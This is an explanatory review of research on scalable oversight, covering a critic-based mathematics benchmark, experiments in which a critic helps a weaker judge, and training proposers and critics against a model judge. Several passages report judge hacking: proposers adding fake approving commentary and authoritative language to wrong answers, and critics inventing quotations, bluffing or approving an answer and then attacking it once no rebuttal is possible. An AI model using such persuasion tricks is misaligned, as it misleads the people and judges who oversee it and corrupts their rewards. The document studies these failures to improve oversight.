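As models take on harder problems, researchers may no longer be able to write an answer key. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, replace it with criticism. In their benchmark, an answer counts as correct if no critic can point to a specific fault that survives checking. The procedure works like this:

1. A model writes a mathematics question and its own answer.
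2. The other models look for faults in both. One confirmed fault is enough to remove the question.
3. Another model answers the question.
4. The author of the question accepts this answer or names a specific fault, such as an error or a missing step.
5. If there is an objection, the two models can debate it, and models that were not involved vote. If they disagree, a person with an advanced degree in mathematics or computer science decides whether the objection is right.

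With the second step, authors can't win by asking impossible questions. The person at the end only has to settle a narrow claim, such as whether a counterexample refutes a lemma, rather than certify a whole solution.

Under the rules, an objection also fails if the answer is wrong but the critic names the wrong fault. However, a critic that makes several claims wins if just one of them identifies a serious error, even if others are false. This could encourage critics to list every fault they can think of. Judges may reject excessively long lists, although no critic in the experiment produced one.

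Eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. This made 352 questions and 2,464 possible pairings of a question with another model. After the models had up to five attempts at each question they wrote, 1,897 pairings remained. The question-writing models accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618. The model judges unanimously upheld 566 objections and rejected 10, and people settled the remaining few dozen.

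An objection was therefore much more likely to succeed than in the earlier example of a fairly good critic, where about half the objections were justified. Several of the models were weak at mathematics, so there were many wrong answers to find. The critic had also written the question and had its own answer, which had already survived criticism. A critic facing a new problem would lack that advantage. Other models made most of the decisions, so no person would have checked an error that they all accepted.

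Marro and colleagues turn the results into rankings with this formula:

chance that an answer survives = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*β* − *α* − *δ*))

In this formula, *β* is the answering model's strength, *α* is the author's strength and *δ* is the extra difficulty of the particular question. If *β* exceeds *α* + *δ* by 2, the answer has about an 88% chance of surviving. The answering scores correlated well with results on three mathematics competitions written by people (rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85).

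The author's score, *α*, is less useful for comparing critics because it combines skill at writing hard questions with skill at finding faults in the answers. Marro and colleagues considered scoring the two skills separately but found that the results could not support separate scores. The outcome is the same whether an answer survives because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error.

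To estimate how many errors the critics had missed, the researchers compared surviving answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 judged that 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%, contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong. The rate was between 14% and 18% for pairs that included a GPT-3.5 answer, but at most 0.4% for pairs from the strongest models. This check cannot detect a mistake that both answers share, so the strongest models could still share errors despite their low rate.

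The ranking of the eight models also hardly changed when weak models, even GPT-3.5, replaced humans in deciding the disputes. But the eight models differed so much in ability that their ranking could stay the same despite many wrong verdicts, so this is only limited evidence that a weak judge can be trusted with an individual dispute.

The method works only in subjects where a wrong answer contains a fault that someone can check without understanding the whole answer, such as a failed test or a false step in a proof. Marro and colleagues warn against extending it to areas such as ethics or policy, where wrong answers may not contain such a fault. Even in mathematics, an answer that survives one group of critics may fail against better ones, so they suggest retesting the same questions as stronger critics become available.

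## A proposer and a critic before a weaker judge

When researchers have an answer key, they can count how many mistakes a critic prevents a judge from making and how many it causes. Elasky and colleagues did this with programming problems and logic puzzles. Their judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

### Tasks, models and baseline

The 976 programming problems came from CodeContests+, a collection of competition problems, and a program counted as right if it passed a set of hidden tests. The 120 puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

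A debate went like this:

1. The proposer writes an answer.
2. The critic, a second copy of the same model, reads the answer, says whether it agrees and gives its reasons.
3. Both argue for their positions in two rounds, speaking simultaneously. Neither may change its position.
4. A weaker model judges whether the answer is right.

The critic never has to attack an answer it thinks is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. Elasky and colleagues also tested how well each judge did when it saw the answer but no arguments.

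They used five pairings of models, each from a single family:

| Tasks | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer's model solves | Judge solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% |

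### Macro-F1

Most of the proposers' answers were right, which makes accuracy a misleading measure of the judge. Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers and 70 are right. A judge who accepts everything is 70% accurate but catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore score the judge separately on right and wrong answers. For each class, the score is

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *w* + *m*)

where *c* is the number of answers the judge correctly puts in the class, *w* is the number it wrongly puts there, and *m* is the number that belong there but that it leaves out. The judge who accepts everything scores 140/170, or 0.82, on right answers and 0 on wrong ones. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, which here is 0.41.

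A judge that accepts 50 of the 70 right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones is also 70% accurate. But its F1 scores are 0.77 for right answers and 0.57 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.67.

Macro-F1 can also differ between two judges when neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge who tossed a coin for each answer would score about 0.48, which is higher than the other judge's 0.41. A debate researcher raised this problem in the comments on the authors' post about the work. If consultancy makes a judge accept more answers, debate could get a higher macro-F1 without making the judge any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

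In reply, the authors calculated what random judges would score if they accepted answers as often as the real ones did. For the larger Qwen pairing, these scores differed by only about one percentage point between debate and consultancy. The authors also used Youden's *J*, the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. It averages zero for any judge that guesses, however often it accepts. Debate's advantage remained significant wherever the authors had claimed one.

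### Gains on three pairings

Debate raised macro-F1 substantially on three pairings and made no significant difference on the other two:

| Proposer and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 points |
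| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 points |

Measured by accuracy, the three gains were between 7.6 and 10.9 points. The puzzle results are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles, and the true macro-F1 gains could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 26 points. The two null results don't rule out a small effect, since the experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than 3 to 5 points.

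To test whether any second opinion would help the judge, the authors also gave it two independent consultants, each with its own answer. On programming problems, this made no significant difference to the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points. The judge seems to have needed a second model that examined the proposer's answer rather than one that defended its own.

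### Fewer missed errors, about as many false alarms

The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. This table gives each kind of mistake as a percentage of all verdicts:

| Proposer and judge | Missed errors: answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | False alarms: answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
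| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 11.3 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 13.8 | 10.3 | 7.5 |

In the three pairings that benefited, moving from consultancy to debate cut missed errors by 7.3, 10.0 and 9.2 percentage points, while false alarms fell by less than 2 points. These changes are measured as shares of all answers, most of which were right, so the drop among wrong answers alone was larger. The Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted roughly 61% of wrong answers after a consultancy and 33% after a debate. The share fell from about 49% to 22% with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and from about 70% to 47% with Opus 4.5.

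The puzzles also show the effect of an unopposed defence. When Opus 4.5 saw only a finished grid, it rejected too many right answers. The proposer's explanation almost eliminated these false alarms but made the judge accept many more wrong answers. Adding a critic reduced these missed errors to near their original level, and the false alarms did not return. So for this judge, the 9.2-point fall in missed errors appears only when debate is compared with consultancy. Compared with the answer alone, debate left missed errors slightly higher and reduced false alarms by 20 points.

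In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal most want to prevent missed errors, because they intend the verdicts to serve as training rewards. They compare the situation to paying an expert according to how good their answer looks to a non-expert. The expert then has a reason to be persuasive, and the harder the work is to inspect, the less its persuasiveness reflects its quality. In this experiment, they only measured the verdicts and did not train a model on them.

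### A critic who knows more than the judge

The paper's explanation for the split is that a critic has to offer a "usable advantage". This means the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

For the first part, they compared the critic's decisions to agree or disagree with the verdicts of a judge who saw the answer alone. The critic's figures below are calculated from the counts in the paper:

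| Proposer and judge | Wrong answers the critic objected to | Critic's objections that were justified | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73% | 85% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 97% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 49% | 92% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 47% | 83% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
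| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 63% | 67% | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The critic was clearly better than the judge on the three pairings where debate helped. The two were about equal on the smaller Qwen pairing, and gpt-oss-20B judged answers better on its own than its critic did.

The benefit of debate depended on whether the critic was better than the judge. A critic can be much better at checking answers than at producing them and still be no better than the judge. All the critics here were better at checking. The models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but classified 76% to 91% of the answers correctly. People often hope that debate will work because of this gap, yet two of the five pairings gained nothing from debate.

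Most of the critics' objections were justified, perhaps partly because these critics were free to agree. Their most common mistake was endorsing a wrong answer. They raised false objections to 0.8–1.7% of all answers on puzzles and 3.0–10.7% on programs. Elasky and colleagues think the rates differ because a false claim about a puzzle's rule has to fit several worked examples, whereas a false account of what a program does can look convincing to anyone who isn't running it. In one case, a critic traced a correct program through an example but forgot a line that reduces a counter, so it got the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the line it had missed, but the critic repeated the faulty trace.

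If the benefit of debate depends on the critic's advantage over the judge, a better judge should gain less from it. The authors tested this by replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. They also tried a simpler prompt for the judge. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own test of the program, which sometimes backfired. In one debate, both sides correctly said that a program was right, but the judge rejected it over a bug that the previous line of code made impossible.

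| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Debate scores hardly changed, while consultancy scores rose, which narrowed the gap. This fits the authors' explanation, but it also means that about half of the headline gain on this pairing came from the original prompt, which made the judge worse when there was no critic. The authors treat 7.3 points as the safer estimate. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains could be inflated too.

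### Checking the critic or summarising it

For the second part of the condition, the authors had a Claude Opus model read transcripts and fill in a questionnaire about each verdict, including whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge did its own checking in 78% to 100% of its correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The other two judges checked less when there was a critic. The rate fell from 82% after a consultancy to 31% after a debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B.

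One programming problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program only ruled out totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples from the problem statement, added one trivial case and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge worked it out again, tried three nodes with an impossible total of 3 (the minimum is 5), and rejected the program.

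A critic's objection can help the judge even after the critic drops it. In one puzzle, Opus 4.6 claimed that the answer consisted of copies and mirror images of the input, one in each quarter of the grid, and got 165 cells wrong. In the consultancy, the judge checked the rows its consultant had presented and accepted the grid. In the debate, the critic objected that the input appeared more than once, then dropped the point. The judge went back to it, found that the worked examples allowed only one copy, and rejected the answer.

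A gpt-oss proposer wrote a program that was correct for every input except 0, for which it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic pointed out that input, though it misreported the output as 0. The judge did not check the objection against the program. It drew up a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, although the program had no such rule. The judge then dismissed the objection and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

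These cases make the distinction clear, but the evidence that it explains the results is weaker. One model reviewer filled in all the questionnaires, and no person checked a sample. The reviewer also came from the same family as the Opus judge, which got the highest marks for checking. Elasky and colleagues rely on large contrasts between formats, which a constant bias in the reviewer would not produce.

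A bigger problem is that judges that appeared to check the critic's claims still tended to agree with the critic. On the three pairings that benefited, the macro-F1 of judges that had heard the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. An updated version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports the judge's recall, the share of a class that it labels correctly. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The paper concludes that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since critics go wrong on harder questions, which the judge would also find harder. But gpt-oss-20B, which rarely checked anything in debates, scored higher than its critic, so it was not only copying. The evidence that the critic must be better than the judge is therefore stronger than the evidence that the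 judge must check the critic's claims.

If the judge mostly adopts the critic's opinion, the judge may seem unnecessary, and using the critic's verdicts directly would have scored about as well on these tasks. The judge becomes useful when the critic has a reason to mislead it, which the critic in this experiment did not have.

### Removing the rebuttals

In another version, the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement, without the two rounds of argument. On the three pairings that benefited, dropping the rounds made no measurable difference to macro-F1, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. With the proposer's answer already written, dropping them also reduced the cost of a programming problem from 6 cents to about 2 cents on the larger Qwen pairing, and the cost of a puzzle from $1.55 to 76 cents with the Opus models.

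The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, did respond to the arguments, but they mostly made it more likely to accept answers rather than more accurate. Compared with seeing only the critic's opening, seeing the full debate made it switch from rejecting to accepting 104 answers and from accepting to rejecting 28. Its false alarms fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of verdicts, but its missed errors rose from 11.1% to 14.9%.

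A right of reply is meant to protect good answers from false objections, but this experiment contained few false objections. On the three pairings that benefited, the critic agreed with the proposer in 70% to 79% of debates and objected wrongly to at most 3.5% of answers. A critic rewarded for winning would presumably object more often, giving the proposer more to rebut. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to verdicts on finished answers and say that rebuttals may still be valuable in training. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, which selected answers for their chance of winning, a rebuttal round improved accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

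### How far the results reach

Elasky and colleagues call their two-part condition a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. The three that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability could explain the split. The other two met neither part of the condition, so it is impossible to tell whether either part would be enough by itself. The critic and judge always came from the same family. A judge might understand a related critic more easily, but might also share its blind spots.

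The updated post adds three pairings on mathematics problems, and debate beat consultancy on two of them. How much debate helped depends heavily on the baseline. With the gpt-oss models, macro-F1 was 0.746 after a debate, 0.682 after a consultancy and 0.750 when the judge saw only the answer, so debate undid the harm from one-sided advocacy but added nothing more. With the larger Qwen models, debate also improved on the answer alone, with a macro-F1 of 0.690 compared with 0.641 for the answer alone and 0.535 after a consultancy.

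Mathematics problems with a single final answer are also awkward for testing a critic. The authors found that models often reached the right number through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months. A critic who exposes such a step has found a real flaw, but the final answer still matches the answer key. Sun and colleagues built their test of flawed reasoning around solutions of this kind.

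The same team had got much worse results a few months earlier. Elasky and Nakasako tested GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B as debaters with smaller judges, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons. The worst case was a programming test in which two proposers defended separate solutions and both could be wrong. The judge, GPT-5-nano, accepted 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, 39% after a consultancy and 30% when it saw no arguments. At the time, they thought the judge accepted claims too readily and acted as if one of two confident opponents had to be right.

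In the later paper, they blame faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the programming benchmark, BigCodeBench. An automated review found problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One task required a series of dates that included both the first and last day, which makes ten days from 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only nine. A debater who defended the natural reading was wrong according to the answer key, and a critic could win by pointing to the faulty test. The credulous judge and the faulty tests may both have contributed. The later experiments changed the models, the tasks and the format at once, so they cannot separate these two possible causes.

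The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also objected, more fundamentally, that a critic who is free to agree and has no stake in the outcome "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and that the purpose of debate is to cope with systems that may be trying to win. The authors agreed that their version was not adversarial and said they wanted to train models under both kinds of rules.

They chose programs and puzzles because they could check the verdicts, but their aim is to supervise work such as research proposals and experimental designs, where a critic might expose a hidden assumption or a confounding factor. They have not tested critics on such work. They recommend that anyone using a critic on a new kind of task first label a small sample by hand, compare the critic's judgement with that of the judge alone, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks what it is told. Even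 the labelling would be difficult for research proposals, because experts may disagree about which ones are sound.

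## Training a proposer and a critic against each other

The critics in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues were not rewarded for winning. If a developer used the judge's verdicts as rewards, the proposer and the critic would both learn whatever persuades the judge.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned high rewards. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model, the judge, decides the rewards, so developers can train models on tasks that have no answer key, such as summarising a long document. But the trained model may earn higher rewards without doing the task any better, which researchers call reward hacking. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a judge's systematic errors. For example, if a judge tends to accept confident answers, the model will learn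 to sound confident.

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether a critic prevents judge hacking or also hacks the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had already trained debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, but those debaters defended assigned sides on questions about stories the judge could not see. In the DeepMind experiments, the proposer writes its own answer and the judge sees the whole problem.

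### One model in both roles

The tasks were mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on half of the problems and kept the other half for validation. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model was then judging a stronger one.

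The researchers compared three set-ups:

1. The proposer writes an answer, and the judge decides whether it is correct.
2. The proposer writes an answer, the critic writes a critique, and the judge decides.
3. The proposer also writes a rebuttal before the judge decides.

In a further run, the researchers replaced the judge with an answer key. Rewards verified against the key give a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve. In the three main set-ups, the researchers used the key only to measure the results.

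The judge votes eight times on each debate, and each side's reward is the share of votes it wins. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. This gives both sides more to learn from than a single verdict would, because a critique that wins only two votes still gets some reward.

One model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. This keeps the two sides about equally capable, as the 2018 proposal recommended. The model reasons before each turn, and neither the judge nor the other side sees that reasoning.

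In a debate with several turns, it can be hard to tell which turn deserves credit for the verdict. The researchers therefore pick one turn at random, keep everything before it fixed, and generate several versions of it, each leading to its own verdict. If four critiques of the same answer score 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, the differences must come from the critiques, any later turns, or chance variation in the votes.

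The judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, even if the reasoning is poor, which makes the critic's job harder. By finding a bad step, the critic shows that the argument fails, but the answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out. Kenton and colleagues think this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge only needs to check one disputed step.

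### The Matthews correlation coefficient

To track the judge's performance during training, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It compares the judge's verdicts with the answer key:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and *TN* is the number of wrong answers it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong answers it accepts (missed errors), and *FN* is the number of right answers it rejects (false alarms). A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1.

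Suppose a proposer gives 70 right and 30 wrong answers, both early and late in training, but becomes better at persuading the judge:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 50 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Judge's accuracy | 70% | 73% |
| MCC | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The proposer's reward has risen by more than half, although its answers are no better. The judge's accuracy has also risen slightly, because most answers are right and the judge now accepts nearly every answer. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a better measure here, and it has fallen because the judge's verdicts now track correctness less closely.

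Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. The fall alone isn't conclusive, because a better proposer might make fewer mistakes but leave the ones that are hardest to spot. If the proposer's accuracy also falls, that rules out this explanation.

### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the MCC steadily fell. Accuracy rose at first, reached a peak and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak. The peaks on the validation problems were:

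| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 72.6% |
| Answer and critique | 74.7% |
| Verified rewards | 77.3% |

To compare the gain with the most that training could have achieved, Kenton and colleagues divide it by the gap between training with a judge alone and training with verified rewards:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers had only one run with verified rewards, whereas they pooled three runs without a critic and four with one. If the verified-reward run's peak had been one percentage point higher or lower, the share would have been about 37% or 57%, respectively. The researchers also calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as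 independent.

Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Finding the peak requires an answer key, so a developer without one would not know when to stop training and might end up with a model that performs well below its peak.

Debate also took longer to reach its peak accuracy. The researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to write answers. These changes may partly explain why accuracy held steady, since a model that changes less at each step could take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, so the run did not simply end before accuracy had time to fall.

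When trained without a critic, the proposer learned to add commentary to its answers as if the judge or an approving critic had written it. About 90% of its answers contained such commentary when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem faulty. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

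In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters. The proposer counted the combinations of letters 1 to 7 that might still be in the pile and answered 2^7, or 128. This assumes that the secretary always types letter 9 straight after lunch, but letter 9 might already be done or might arrive later in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, which gives a total of 704. The proposer followed its wrong answer with a long series of approving remarks, and the judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

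With a critic, the proposer no longer showed these habits late in training, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty. Most of the critic's objections were to skipped steps or ambiguous wording. The objections to wording won some votes but rarely a majority.

Some critiques worked as intended. In one debate the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It assumed that a quantity in the expression could reach a certain lower limit, and the critic replied that no three positive numbers would produce that limit. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the answer. In another debate the critic attacked a correct solution for mishandling a special case. The judge redid the calculation, found that the proposer had handled the case properly, and accepted the answer.

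### Why judge hacking spreads to new problems

Training with verified rewards produced a large gap between rewards on the training and validation problems, while training with a judge produced a much smaller one. The smaller gap isn't clearly an advantage, because it also means that persuasive tricks carried over well to the validation problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas a mathematical method may help with only a few.

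A model trained with verified rewards on only a fifth of the training problems did better on those problems but worse on new ones. Having fewer problems hurt the answer-only run less, at least as measured by reward. A few questions on which a judge is easy to fool might therefore be enough to teach a model to fool it generally.

The researchers also looked for the cycle that the 2018 proposal warned about, in which debaters forget how to expose lies. They matched each version of the proposer with slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and vice versa. The proposer seemed to improve for the first 40% of training and the critic for the first 25%, after which the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. But the matched versions were only 5% of the training run apart, so this test might miss skills that the model loses more gradually.

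### Word limits

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer texts and soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to believe longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the players.

They therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The proposer's original answer had no limit. They chose this asymmetry because debates had been one-sided when both sides had equal freedom. A critic that wins every debate is of little use in training, since the proposer gets the same low reward whether its answer is right or wrong.

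The word limits kept training stable, and peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy did not fall.

A short critique can point out an arithmetic mistake, but it may not have room to explain a subtle error in a long argument. Honest debaters in 2019 had the same difficulty with a 250-character limit. None of the main runs allowed more than 150 words, so we can't tell from them how much a longer, honest explanation would have helped. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge or a better protocol might make it possible to relax the limits.

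### Instructions and rewards

The critic's instructions made surprisingly little difference. Under the "honest broker" prompt, the critic was supposed to confirm a correct solution and otherwise explain the single error that changed the answer. Under the "incentive-aligned" prompt, it was supposed to give the strongest evidence against the solution. If it could find no mistake, it was supposed to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking, without endorsing the solution.

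Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and the two prompts led to the same adversarial behaviour and nitpicking. This happened because a critic that confirms a correct answer has an expected reward of zero, while one that raises a weak objection and wins a single vote gets 0.125.

In separate runs, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Its accuracy was at first much lower than that of a normally instructed proposer, but the rewards trained it to ignore the instruction, and it reached a similar peak. In the answer-only version, this took about 20% of the training steps. The researchers think solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

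Kenton and colleagues then told the critic to mislead as well, in front of a weakened judge. The critic invented errors throughout training, which led the judge to make worse decisions. Even so, the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same as in a debate without misleading instructions. They describe these tests as mild, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one that had only received a bad instruction.

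### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Adding a rebuttal gave no benefit in preliminary tests with the normal judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The weakened judge's MCC held up best with a rebuttal, less well with only a critique and worst with neither, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and only a critique.

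The critic behaved worse when the judge was weakened. It often bluffed by inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. A judge that can't do the mathematics has trouble telling valid objections from false ones, and a rebuttal gives the proposer a chance to correct a false one. In one debate, the critic urged the judge to examine a calculation without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer explained that the calculation was standard, and the judge accepted its answer.

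Rebuttals mattered more with this judge than in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, where the critics raised few false objections. But the rebuttals were far from ideal arguments, since the proposer also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic. Kenton and colleagues regard the better judgements as encouraging, but say that neither side behaved as they had hoped.

Weakening the judge made it worse at recognising right answers and also widened the gap between its ability and the proposer's. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these effects by training two small models on school arithmetic with judges of different sizes and no critic. In one comparison, the smaller model had a judge with 3 billion parameters, and the larger model had one with 7 billion. The ability gap was wider in the first pair, where the judge was more capable than the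 model. If a judge's strength relative to the model prevented hacking, the first judge should have taken at least as long to fool as the second, but the smaller model fooled it about 3.5 times sooner.

Across 12 pairings, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to accept fewer wrong answers later. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Wang's results suggest that a judge's skill matters at least as much as the gap, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two effects statistically. The judge was larger than the model it judged in almost all the pairings, so the results are only indirect evidence about weak judges overseeing stronger models.

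### Why it was hard to persuade the judge of the truth

A critic might perform poorly because it can't find errors, or because it finds them but fails to convince the judge. To learn which, Kenton and colleagues separately trained critics on solutions from a fixed model and rewarded them based on the answer key, which the main debate runs did not use.

One critic earned its reward by correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. Another earned its reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to support right answers as well as refute wrong ones, and it improved only slowly. The model could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers, but it struggled much more to learn to use that knowledge to change the judge's mind.

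The researchers suggest two explanations but have tested neither. The judge's votes may vary so much by chance that the critic's reward doesn't show which arguments worked. Or the critique may have too little effect on the judge's votes. If the judge gives seven or eight votes to a wrong answer whatever the critic writes, good and bad critiques earn nearly the same reward, and the critic can learn little from it.

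The result resembles the gap Saunders and colleagues found between detecting a flaw and explaining it to a person. It may also help explain why debate closed less than half of the gap to verified rewards, although Kenton and colleagues say they do not know why accuracy levelled off where it did.

### When spurious objections win

The DeepMind paper compares its results with concurrent experiments by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their proposer became more accurate, but judge hacking got worse during training. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to approve the solution in its first turn and attack it in its second, when the proposer could no longer reply.

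The proposer could still improve because right answers remained more likely to win than wrong ones. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. The judge rejects most right answers, but a right answer still gets an average reward of 0.20, compared with 0.05 for a wrong one, so training continues to favour right answers. Arcadia Alignment makes the same point, that a judge's accuracy need not rise as long as its rewards remain informative on average. However, a judge this unreliable would be no use for deciding whether to trust a particular answer, and the training signal would disappear if the critic learned to win every time.

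The two projects differed in several ways that could explain why one critic took over and the other did not. Wells and colleagues used the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B on an easier set of problems, most of which it could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or fragments of words. In the DeepMind experiments, the models still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. The DeepMind team also used more capable models and trained all of their parameters.

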